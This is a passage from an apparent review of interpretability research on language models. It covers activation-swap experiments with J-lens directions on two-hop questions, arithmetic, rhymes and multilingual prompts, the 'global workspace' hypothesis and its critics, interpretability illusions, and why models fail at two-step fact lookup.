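They then tried 50 two-hop questions, replacing each intermediate with a random one from the same category. A trial counted as a success only if the answer implied by the new intermediate became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An edit that merely damaged the computation would sometimes produce the implied answer by luck on a question about legs, where few answers are plausible, but it could hardly do so this often across different kinds of question.

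*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests the two parts of such an edit, deleting the old concept and adding the new one, both together and separately. It builds directions for concepts that may span several tokens and swaps them between pairs of prompts that ask for the same relation. Across five models, the swap promoted the other prompt's answer in 27.6 to 60.9 percent of trials. Most of the effect came from adding the new concept. With the J-lens version of the directions, adding it without deleting the old one promoted the other prompt's answer in 20 to 58 percent of trials, while deleting the old one without adding the new one did so in only 4 to 5 percent.

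Similar edits work when the first step starts from an image. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) used 40 questions about national flags, such as which administrative division contains the capital of the country shown. Editing the country alone could redirect the final answer, and editing the capital as well gave better control. The method excluded the final answer's tokens when selecting what to edit.

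The 30 percent of failures on Sonnet and Opus could have several causes. The J-lens direction might be a poor estimate of the one the model uses, the intermediate might have no single token, the model might have computed the answer without the intermediate, or it might compute with the intermediate in a separate encoding. Some evidence supports the first two. On 112 pairs of concepts, J-lens swaps worked much less often for concepts of several tokens, while swaps along the template lens's directions showed no such decline. In Qwen 3.6 27B, *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens* found that deleting the J-lens vectors for "what does this mean" usually had no effect, but pushing the activations further in the opposite direction did. According to the post, the vector only approximates the true direction, so deleting it leaves part of the concept behind.

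Gurnee and colleagues edited every position at once, so we can't tell from their success rates which copy of the intermediate result the second lookup uses. The position can matter a great deal, as it did with the Dallas prompt.

### Could the edit be inserting the answer?

The vector for "spider" might contain a little of "eight", and the vector for "ant" a little of "six". Swapping the animals would then also swap the numbers, changing the answer without any lookup. But if that were how the swap worked, exchanging "eight" and "six" directly should change the answer at the same layers, and more strongly.

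Gurnee and colleagues compared the two edits over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. So there are layers where changing "spider" changes the answer but changing "eight" doesn't, as one would expect if the model hasn't looked up the number of legs yet. The comparison covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, and because the 17 percent is a median, the swapped intermediate may still have carried part of the answer on some questions.

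In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda considers a subtler alternative for prompts such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The output direction for "Paris" may be roughly the sum of the direction for "France" and a general direction for capitals. The model could then infer in parallel something French from "champagne" and a capital from the question, then add the two. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction would produce "Beijing" by addition, even though the model never looked up a capital.

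Nanda doubts this explanation for Claude because of the timing. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" both worked by carrying a general Frenchness, swapping either should be about equally effective in the middle layers. The same argument counts against the simpler idea that the two vectors just happen to be similar.

The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B by Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia lacks this protection, because swapping the answer worked better there. On some prompts the two swaps worked about equally well, as the addition hypothesis predicts, and Nanda suspects that the easy facts included many pairs like France and Paris that are related in this simple way. The team had to write new questions that Qwen could answer without written reasoning, and had not refined them much. They also computed the J-lens from only 25 passages, though that was probably enough.

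In other parts of the replication, swapping an intermediate in another language changed the output as expected, and swapping an item the model was about to name had a weak effect in the expected direction. But for two-step facts, the Qwen result doesn't show that the model uses the intermediate at all, so it can't show how the model encodes it.

### Splitting a probe in two

The swaps show that a later lookup can use J-lens directions, but they don't rule out other directions. "Spider" might also be encoded outside J-space, the part of the activations that a few J-lens vectors can account for, and the lookup might use that encoding just as well.

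To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate without using the J-lens. For China, for example, they collected prompts that imply the country through different clues and ask different questions about it. They averaged the activations over these prompts and subtracted the average for all the intermediates, which gave them a difference-in-means probe. Because the clues and questions vary, no single clue or answer should dominate the probe.

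They then approximated each probe by a sum of 25 J-lens vectors with nonnegative coefficients. This sum, the J-space part, typically explained 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance. If there were a separate encoding of China, it would most naturally be in the remainder. They repeated the swap on 90 two-hop questions, exchanging only one part of the probe at a time.

Exchanging the J-space part changed the answer to the one implied by the new intermediate in 61 percent of trials, about the same as exchanging the raw J-lens vectors (60 percent). Exchanging the remainder did so in 28 percent of trials, but in only 6 percent when the J-space coordinates of the original intermediate were held at their normal values. The researchers interpret this to mean that the remainder mostly works indirectly, by leading later layers to write the new concept into J-space, where the lookup reads it.

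A parallel experiment used the same split to test how the model states a value. The model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. The researchers built a vector for each item from prompts of the form "Tell me about [item]" and split it using 16 J-lens vectors, which carried only 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

| What the edit exchanges | Two-hop answer changes (top prediction) | Named item changes (top five predictions) |
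|---|---|---|
| Raw J-lens vectors | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% | 0% |

This is good evidence that the encoding Claude uses to state an intermediate is also used in later steps. If the lookup mainly used a separate encoding, exchanging the remainder should have changed more answers than exchanging the J-space part. Exchanging the J-space part is far more effective in both columns, though the columns aren't directly comparable because they differ in the vectors, the strength of the edits and the criterion for success.

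The figures are weaker evidence that the remainder contributes nothing. Suppose the components that look up a capital get 0.6 of their evidence about the country from the J-space part and 0.4 from the remainder, and select the country with more evidence. Exchanging the J-space part would always change the answer, because the new country would have 0.6 of the evidence, while exchanging the remainder would never change it, because the new country would have only 0.4. Counting changed answers would then suggest that only the J-space part matters, even though the remainder supplies 0.4 of the evidence. Holding the J-space coordinates fixed has a similar problem, because it blocks the indirect route but also keeps supplying evidence for the old country.

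Another experiment limits how much a separate encoding could do alone. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was likely to output. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from near the ceiling to near zero, so whatever remained was not enough to answer them. But the edit removes much more than the intermediate result, so the model may also have lost information about the question.

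It isn't clear what the other 85 to 90 percent of a probe's variance does. Some of it may not encode the intermediate at all, because an average over prompts about China contains whatever those prompts have in common, including associated facts and topics. Gurnee and colleagues also graphed how J-lens vectors at one layer contribute to those at the next, and found that most of the influence on the output passed through the remainder outside these vectors. Some of that influence is probably grammar and bookkeeping, but the graphs don't separate this from computation on the intermediate.

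### Intermediate values in arithmetic

Arithmetic allows a more precise test because each step has an exact result. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens had shown 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of its list in that order in Claude Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues used directions that didn't come from the J-lens to check whether the model uses these values at the same depths where they topped the list. To change 21 to another value, they averaged activations over many prompts where the first sum had that value, subtracted the average over prompts where it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer.

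Changing 21 in this way altered the answer only around layer 71 on the paper's 0-to-100 scale. Changing 42 altered it around layer 79, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. These are the depths at which the J-lens first shows each value clearly. That changing 21 has no effect after layer 71 suggests the model has already used it to compute 42. Nanda finds the agreement in depth especially convincing because the two methods find their directions so differently. By itself, though, this agreement shows only that a value becomes readable when the model uses it, not that reading and use involve the same direction.

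Coordinate swaps on Sonnet 4.5, with the same prompt, test whether the read-out direction also works as an input. Swapping 21 for 63 made 133 the top answer, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Swapping 42 for 63 made 70 the top answer, which is 63 + 7. Both edits insert the same J-lens vector for 63, so the different results can't come from an answer already contained in that vector. The model must apply the remaining steps of the calculation to whatever value the edit puts in place. I find this the clearest case of a read-out direction working as an input.

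An operation can itself be an intermediate result. The researchers' graph of this calculation had a named component for "doubled" but none for the number 2. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7).

The results were different for the inputs. Swapping 4 or 17 for another number had essentially no effect, and swapping 7 made the implied answer more likely but not the top one. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside J-space. But they made these swaps only in the upper half of the layers, so the model might already have added 4 and 17 in the lower half. Timing is harder to use as an explanation for the partial effect of swapping 7, because the model adds 7 last. Either the model represents 7 partly in another format, or, as the researchers suggest, it has combined "plus 7" into a single operation that has no token.

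In one case, Qwen clearly uses a value, but the J-lens vector isn't the way to change it. When *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens* asked Qwen for the least common multiple of two numbers, "gcd" (greatest common divisor) appeared in the J-lens on every question tested. One way to compute the answer is to multiply the numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor. For 27 and 90, this gives 2,430 / 9 = 270.

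Editing along the J-lens vector for "gcd" didn't control the answer, which isn't too surprising because the word names a kind of quantity, not its value. The team therefore averaged activations over 20 prompts for each divisor from 2 to 10, and swapped the direction for 9 with the direction for 3. Qwen then answered 810, which is 2,430 / 3. This shows that Qwen computes with the divisor, even though the J-lens arithmetic test failed on the same model. It doesn't show whether Qwen would use the same direction to state the divisor if asked.

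### A planned rhyme and a choice of strategy

An intermediate result can also be a word the model plans to write. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the J-lens already showed "fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the edit affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

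Here the same vector represents a word the model will output later and influences the words it writes before that one. Nanda concludes that the model works out which word would naturally come before the planned one. A more modest explanation is that the vector for "light" directly raises the probability of "morning" because the two words often occur together. The timing comparison covered only two-hop facts, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

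Another example is harder to explain by word associations. The model was given a series of choices between A and B, ending with A, and told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. At the final full stop, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these strategies between the prompts reversed the choice in both. Nanda sees no good alternative to the straightforward explanation that the model settles on a strategy, stores it at the full stop and uses it to choose the letter. "Repeat" has no fixed association with A and leads to it only because A was the last choice.

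### English intermediates in other languages

When the prompt asks in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), Sonnet 4.5 answers 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" along with the Chinese answer. Swapping the English words for "long" and "longer" changed the output to 长, the Chinese word for "long". The direction that would make the model say "big" in English is therefore also used by a later step that produces Chinese.

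Nanda is cautious about how much this shows. Translations of the same word probably have similar vectors that differ mainly by a direction for the language, so editing the English word also edits most of the Chinese one. English words may also rank higher in lenses just because their unembedding rows are longer. These points make it less certain that the shared encoding is specifically English, but they don't undermine the idea that it is shared.

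*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had found similar patterns with the logit lens. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its activations from layer 17 up to the final layers were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, the activations for English text went through a stage where they were closer to Chinese. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, showed no clear intermediate language.

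Their interventions vary in strength. In one, they tried to make Llama-3's Spanish and Chinese text more positive by adding the activation for "Good" minus the activation for "Bad". The average sentiment rose from 0.143 to 0.159 for the Spanish text and from 0.178 to 0.179 for the Chinese text. Since these averages varied by about 0.03 between repeated runs, the increases provide little evidence that the intervention worked in either language.

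An experiment with code is more persuasive. In Python, `range(end)` counts from 0, while `range(start, end)` counts from a chosen number. The researchers subtracted the unembedding row for "end" from the row for "start" and added the result to Llama-2's layer 17 activation at the opening bracket. In up to 67 percent of 159 cases, the model wrote the two-argument form, beginning with 0. It used a direction for the word "start" to compute what kind of argument to write, without writing the word itself.

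In an audio model, they similarly replaced one animal's name with another's while the model listened to animal sounds, and the answer to "Is this animal a mammal?" shifted in the expected direction. Like the legs prompt, this question requires the model to use the animal to work out something else. Both experiments used the rows of the unembedding without a correction for the layer, so they support sharing in a more literal sense than the J-lens does, although in smaller and older models.

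### Can a patch create the effect it measures?

An edit can change the answer exactly as predicted and still mislead us about how the model works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion. Suppose axis 1 of an activation carries a variable *z*, which is 1 or −1, and no later component reads this axis. Axis 2 is always 0 on real text, but a later component would respond to a nonzero value.

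A run with *z* = −1 then has the activation (−1, 0), and a run with *z* = 1 has (1, 0). If a researcher patches from the second run into the first only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the first activation becomes (0, 1). Axis 2 has a value it never has in normal use, so the later component responds and the output changes. The diagonal therefore looks like an encoding of *z* that the model uses. Replacing the entire activation would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

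In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the technical definition of an illusion also covers explanations that are intuitive and desirable. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they credit the examples with advancing the field. The dispute is about methods such as distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen change in behaviour, and which could well arrive at the diagonal.

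The J-lens doesn't search for a direction that changes the answer to a particular question. In the two-axis example, its derivative along axis 1 would be zero, so the J-lens vector would lie along axis 2. The activation along axis 2 is 0, so the lens would show nothing and a swap would have nothing to exchange. This protection is incomplete because the J-lens averages over many contexts. If axis 1 matters in other texts, the vector would again mix both axes.

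The split probe is more exposed to this problem. A natural difference of (2, 0) can be split into (1, 1) and (1, −1), each of which moves the activation along axis 2, although their sum does not. In principle, the J-space part of a probe could therefore change answers through a pathway that the complete probe would leave inactive. Edits that follow a complete difference between real activations are safer, which is a reason to give weight to the arithmetic patches and Merin's experiment. In Merin's experiment, replacing the whole activation at the city's token changed the capital slightly more often than replacing only the country subspace, so the smaller edit didn't depend on an artificial combination of directions.

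A swap can also affect concepts other than the two being swapped. *JLence*, a small reproduction project on GitHub, exchanged "France" and "China" in models of up to 9 billion parameters, then applied the same edit to a prompt about Germany's capital. If the edit affected only France, the answer should have stayed the same. It did in Qwen2.5-7B, where the probability of "Beijing" remained about 0.005. But in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, the edit changed the top answer from "Berlin", with a probability of 0.58, to "Beijing", with a probability of 0.72. The vector for France presumably overlaps with those for other European countries, so in that model the edit was closer to replacing any European country with China.

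## One piece of information, several uses

The two-hop swaps show that a later lookup can use the same direction Claude would use to state an intermediate result. We can compare the two uses more directly by keeping the information the same and changing only what the model has to do with it. If an edit changes what a model says about a text but not how it continues the text, the model probably doesn't rely on the edited encoding for both.

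### The language of a passage

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues ran this comparison on eight prose passages, each written in an obvious but unnamed language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the text, or check whether the language changes partway through. The researchers swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language at the question's tokens. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage.

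| Task | Normal answer | After swapping Spanish and French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the language change? (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

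Across the eight passages, the stated language and the answers that depend on it changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while answers on the other two tasks hardly changed. The J-lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four tasks, even though the model used that encoding only for some of them.

The two null results are weaker evidence than they look. The edit covered the question but not the passage, so a model that continues a Spanish text can attend directly to the Spanish words. The check for a foreign sentence is also flawed because the swap exchanges two languages. A passage in Spanish and French still contains two languages after the swap, so a model that relied on these vectors could still correctly answer "Yes".

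Even if there is only one encoding, the same edit can also affect two tasks differently, because later components may respond to it differently. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, describes the effect of a small edit as the dot product of the change in the activations and the gradient of the difference between two answers' scores. The gradient depends on the prompt, so the same edit can have effects of different size or sign on different prompts.

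Shu tested this in Qwen2.5 by editing how the model represents the relation between entities in a prompt, with "red" and "blue" as the possible answers. A direction fitted with one kind of question also ranked these relations correctly with another kind, for pairs of names not used in the fitting. But the edit's average effect on the choice of answer was +0.0065 logits (the units of the model's scores) with one way of presenting the prompt and −0.0018 with another. Both effects change the odds of an answer by less than one percent, so they show that a reversal is possible but are little evidence that it matters for what the model writes.

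### The length of a line

To continue a text with fixed-width line breaks, a model needs some measure of how long the lines are. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model 11 such passages and had it continue the text, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number when spelled out, such as F for "forty-six". In the first-letter task, as in the legs prompt, the model has to compute with a value it doesn't output.

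When the model continued one of the passages, it broke the lines at about the right column, but the J-lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When it was asked about the length of a line, it answered "46" and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When it was asked about the first letter, numbers appeared at even more positions.

The researchers then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The stated length changed to 65, close to the 66 that an exact replacement implies, and the first letter changed from F to S. The line breaks did not move. The other passages gave similar results.

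This is good evidence that a model can use information in one form and state it in another. The line breaks show that the model has information about length. The blank readout is also evidence, because the lens does find the number in the same passages when a question requires it. The failed swap is weaker evidence, because swapping nearly inactive vectors changes almost nothing.

The two uses may still involve different variables. To break a line, a model may need only a rough estimate of how much room is left, not the number 46. When a question requires the number, the model could derive it from this estimate or compute it directly from the text, and the experiment doesn't show which.

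Grammar gives a similar result. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same short passage after asking it either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text. When it was asked to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, the model answered "unacceptable", and the lens showed neither "adjective" nor "adj". When it was asked for the part of speech, these labels appeared at three positions in the passage. With another passage, "past" appeared only when the model had to say when the events took place. The predicted words always had the right property, so the model was using the grammatical information whether or not the lens showed its label.

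### Flexible and routine use

When the model gives the first letter of a line's length or names the famous author, it uses a value that it doesn't state. Both answers change when the researchers edit the direction for stating that value, so these results don't fit a division between output and internal use. Gurnee and colleagues suggest a division between flexible use, which includes reporting a value, and routine use. In their view, a value enters J-space when the model has to pass it to whatever computation the prompt requires, while a well-practised computation can bypass J-space.

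There is reason to expect this, because Nanda's argument for shared formats doesn't apply to a concept that only one component writes and only one reads. Line breaking could plausibly be such a concept.

The evidence about how the model reports a concept comes mainly from experiments that split concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top answers far more often than swapping the remainder did. The researchers scaled the edits to the same size, so the difference doesn't come from a larger edit.

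They found the same pattern when they asked the model to report any thought planted in its activations. Adding the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the activations on the user's message made the model report lightning, but only at the point in its answer where it named the thought. The J-space parts of concept vectors produced reports nearly as often as the J-lens vectors, while the rest of each vector rarely did, even at several times the strength.

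The definition of the J-lens partly accounts for a strong result for report, but it doesn't guarantee that many different computations can use the same vector. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that ask different things about the same subject, such as the capital of France, its main language and its continent. They then replaced the vector for France with the one for China in exactly the same way in every prompt.

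They did this for countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions and four subjects in each category. Each question had 12 possible swaps, for a total of 192. The model's top prediction became the answer implied by the new subject in 76 swaps (40 percent), and in 101 (53 percent) when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. Swaps worked best for countries and mostly failed where the original subject's vector was weak before the edit, as it was for number words.

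So editing the shared vector often works, but many lookups don't change with it. Some failures may occur because the edit comes too late. It covers only intermediate layers, and unlike in a two-hop question, the subject appears in the prompt, so earlier layers may have already looked up the capital at the word "France". Other failures may come from imprecise J-lens vectors.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) is a set of responses, invited by Anthropic, in which several experts discuss the idea of a shared workspace. One response is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. They accept that some of Claude's representations are unusually accessible for report and reasoning, but they aren't convinced that these form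 a single system. Separate mechanisms might make some representations accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing.

Butlin and colleagues also point out that we should expect the J-lens to find vectors with large effects inside the model, so the broad influence of these vectors is weak evidence of a common mechanism. The one-vector test partly answers this objection, because the model can use the same vector for China to produce a capital, a language and a continent. But the test doesn't show that countries and months reach later computations by the same route. That matters less for whether stating a value and computing with it share an encoding, since each value could have one direction that serves both uses even if there is no system common to all values.

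### What fails without J-space

If J-space mainly supports flexible use of information, removing its contents should leave performance on routine tasks intact. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks. They removed the most active J-lens vectors, as they had when two-hop accuracy fell close to zero, and varied the range of layers. The table leaves out the two versions of a mathematics test.

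| Almost unaffected, even over the widest range of layers | Fell well below the score of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions without options) |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | Two-hop questions |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Classifying sentiment | Translation |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable) | Summarization |
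| | Decoding a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed amount |
| | Writing sonnets |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the edit harmed the model's performance much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues infer that written steps replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in J-space.

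They also applied the edit to ordinary documents. At most positions, it disturbed the next-token prediction much less than it disturbed answers to two-hop questions. The predictions it did disturb often relied on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those cases, the model still continued the text fluently, but more generically. So continuing a text is not always a routine task.

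The researchers conclude that without J-space, the model can still classify and compare things but can't assemble an abstract description of a context and generate text from it. The form of the answer could also explain the results. Most tasks in the left column require a label, a choice among given options or words from the prompt, while most on the right require new content. The edit spares only words that are likely to come next, so it can remove words that the model plans to write a little later in a translation or a sonnet. Some of the failures may therefore come from damage to the output itself.

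This would explain why performance holds up on MMLU but not on TriviaQA, although both test recalled knowledge. It is much less convincing for two-hop questions, where the answers are short and swaps provide separate evidence.

### Is "routine" defined independently?

The distinction between flexible and routine use is informative only if someone can classify a task before seeing whether it needs J-space. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they can't do this for an arbitrary task. They chose the language and line-length tasks because the distinction seemed clear in those cases. They also suggest that independence from J-space could serve as an operational definition of "automatic", but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass J-space would be true by definition.

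The results in the table are also hard to guess in advance. Translation fails, although it is surely well practised, while picking the odd one out survives despite requiring the model to find what the other items have in common. The researchers list one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't depend on J-space, yet asking for the capital of France is one-step recall, and swapping the country's J-lens vector often changes the answer. Both findings can be true if the vector is enough to redirect the lookup but the lookup can also work without it, in which case tasks can't be sorted simply into those that use J-space and those that bypass it.

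Their more specific criterion is that J-space matters when the prompt determines which computation will receive a value. This could be tested on a model as it learns a new task. With practice, the same computation should depend less on J-space, and a new question about the same value should restore the dependence.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory of consciousness, propose borrowing the classification from experiments on people. In one kind of experiment, people learn that one stimulus predicts another. They can learn this without awareness if the stimuli overlap in time, but not if a gap of a second or two separates them.

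The version for Claude used word sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". Dehaene and colleagues report preliminary results in which removing J-space impairs prediction of the last word when many words separate it from the first, but not when the two are adjacent. This is better evidence for the distinction, because the classification comes from outside the model. But predictions over longer gaps may simply be harder, and an edit that does general damage would probably affect harder predictions more.

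Another of their suggestions led to an experiment that makes the role of report less clear. The model read a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the implied concept, France, or something else from the same category. The researchers removed the J-lens vector for France from either the earlier or the later part of the middle layers.

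Removing the vector in the later part made the model less likely to write "France" under both instructions, as expected if the vector there represents a word the model is about to output. Removing the vector in the earlier part hardly affected naming, but made the model fail to avoid "France" about five times as often. Dehaene and colleagues compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in suppressing a habitual response.

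So the model needs the J-lens vector at those earlier layers to avoid naming the concept, but it can name the concept without it. This result doesn't fit a simple grouping of report with flexible use. Naming an obvious concept may be fairly routine, and the model can apparently write the concept into J-space later if the earlier copy is missing. The same direction can therefore be used for an internal decision at one depth and for the output at another, much as "Texas" had different effects at different positions in the Dallas prompt.

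### Two copies of a character's trait

A model can also encode a fact in two ways that support different questions, even when all of the questions require using the fact flexibly. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how Qwen3-32B keeps track of several characters. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in turn. Each description took four sentences and implied one of 15 traits, such as bravery. They then trained a probe on the activation at the end of each sentence to recover the traits of all the characters described so far.

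An ordinary linear probe uses the same direction for "brave" everywhere. Their probe had several sets of directions, or *slots*, and learned which slots to use for each character at each position. It was right 29.7 percent of the time with one slot, 47.0 percent with two, and 56.3 percent with four. Chance is about 7 percent. One slot specialized in the character the text was describing, and another in the character before. The weights of these two slots had a correlation of only 0.11. The similarities among traits also differed between the two slots, so one isn't just a rotated version of the other.

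Low similarity is unsurprising here, because "this character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" are different statements. If the model used one direction for both, it could easily mix up the characters. It is more interesting to ask which copy of a trait the model uses when either would work.

Bogdan and Lindsey ran 200 trials for each of four questions, using short lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool." In this example, Alice's height is available in the current-character slot at her own sentence and in the previous-character slot at Bob's.

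| Question | Does changing the copy at Alice's sentence affect the answer? | Does changing the copy at Bob's sentence affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone tall? | Yes | Virtually no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | Yes | No |
| Who came after Alice? | Yes | Yes |
| Do any neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | No clear effect | Yes |

To test whether the model notices that someone is tall, they replaced the activations at one character's sentence with those from a prompt that gives Alice a different trait. To test how it finds the tall character's name or who came after Alice, they used a prompt in which two characters had exchanged traits or names, and replaced the activations at either both characters' sentences or the two sentences right after them. In the question about who came after Alice, the copy concerns her name instead of her height. A position's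 *keys* determine how strongly later positions attend to it, and its *values* are the content they copy from it. Replacing the keys at the sentences right after the two characters had more effect than replacing the values, which suggests that the model finds Bob by looking for the position marked as coming after Alice.

For the question about opposite traits, replacing whole activations could have carried over a conflict that the model had already detected. To avoid this, the researchers added a direction for the previous character's trait at Bob's trait word. Adding the opposite of "cool" to the input of the MLP blocks made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the reverse edit made it less likely. The same edit to the keys and values did not have this effect. So the MLP blocks at Bob's trait word seem to compare the two traits.

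Asking whether anyone is tall is a particularly clear test because one tall character is enough for a "yes". A model that used both copies should therefore have become more likely to answer "yes" after an edit to either. The model doesn't use the copy at Bob's sentence to answer this question, even though a probe can find the trait there.

Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel between these slots and J-space, since in both cases only one form of the information is available for explicit questions about it. The parallel isn't exact, because "Who came after Alice?" and "What is the tall character's name?" both require the model to output a name, and neither is obviously more routine. The difference seems to be whether a question concerns one character or the relation between two. So a format can be available to some flexible computations but not others.

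The model normally loses little by ignoring the second copy, because it can attend back to Alice's sentence. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore wrote sentences that encourage a model to store two facts at the same word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." They used 400 prompts to ask models who prepares or consumes what.

When a single sentence combined the facts, Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and several much larger models often answered incorrectly. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most reliable on the combined sentences. They might bind each person to an action within a single vector, or they might avoid the problem by storing one of the facts at the next token. The researchers tested these two models only through their answers, which don't show whether the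 second copy has become more widely usable or the models work around its limits.

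## Two-step lookup: when the first result cannot feed the second step

Suppose a model learns from one text that Tom's mother is Ruth, and from another that Ruth's employer is Lego. The first text trains it to output "Ruth". The second trains it to output "Lego" when "Ruth" is one of its input tokens. Neither text trains the model to encode "Ruth" the same way when it outputs the name as when it reads it.

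This makes no difference if the model writes out its reasoning. Once it has written "Ruth", the word enters the first layer like any other token, and the model can look up the employer just as it did in training. But to complete "The employer of Tom's mother is" directly, the model has to use its internal result as the key for the second lookup. Ruth is the *bridge entity*, the unstated result of the first lookup. Successful swaps show that large models can do this with some familiar facts, but models often fail on such questions even when they can recall each fact separately.

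### Wrong format or wrong layer

The second lookup can fail because the first result has the wrong format. If the token "Ruth" reaches the employer lookup as the vector (1, 0), but the first lookup writes Ruth as (0, 1), an MLP unit that reads along (1, 0) gets an input of zero. The first result can also come too late. If layer 4 stores Ruth's employer but the model works out "Ruth" only in layer 6, layer 4 has already run and can't use the result, even if the vector has the right format.

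A wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but some experiments should turn out differently.

| Experiment | If only the layer is wrong | If only the format is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the first result, unchanged, below the layers that store the second fact | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| Replace the first result, where it appears, with the vector that the bridge entity has as an input token | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
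| Train the later layers to give the second fact when they receive the first result | Correct answer | Correct answer |

The third experiment can't separate the explanations, because it teaches the later layers both the fact and the format.

### A second copy of the facts

Much of the recent work builds on *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024). They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random relations to others, for a total of 40,000 facts. They then trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer on all of these facts and on many two-step combinations of them. They reserved five percent of the facts, which the model saw on their own but never as part of a two-step example.

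After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99 percent of its training examples, but its accuracy on new combinations of ordinary facts had never exceeded 9.2 percent. With about 50 times as much training, that accuracy became almost perfect. Researchers call such late generalization *grokking*. On combinations of reserved facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

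Wang and colleagues traced this to the layers in which the model stores its facts. The lower layers look up the first fact and produce the bridge entity by layer 5. The higher layers then look up the second fact, so a copy of that fact must be stored there too. Training creates this copy only if the fact appears as the second step of some example, and reserved facts never do.

Layer 5 encoded the bridge entity in the failing cases, just as it did in the successful ones. Successful lookups begin at that depth, which suggests that the fact needed for the second step was stored in the wrong layer, not that the first result was missing. A comparison task supports this. The model could compare an attribute of two entities, such as their ages, even with reserved facts. It can look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so it doesn't need a second copy of either.

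Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used almost the same data and architecture but tested reserved first facts and reserved second facts separately. The model eventually reached over 80 percent accuracy when only the first fact was reserved, but stayed near zero when only the second was.

This comparison comes close to showing whether the upper layers fail because the bridge entity is in the wrong format or because they lack the second fact. They can use a bridge entity that comes from a reserved fact, so its format suits them. When the second fact is reserved, they fail because they lack that fact, since the bridge entity comes from an ordinary fact and has the same format as in the successful cases.

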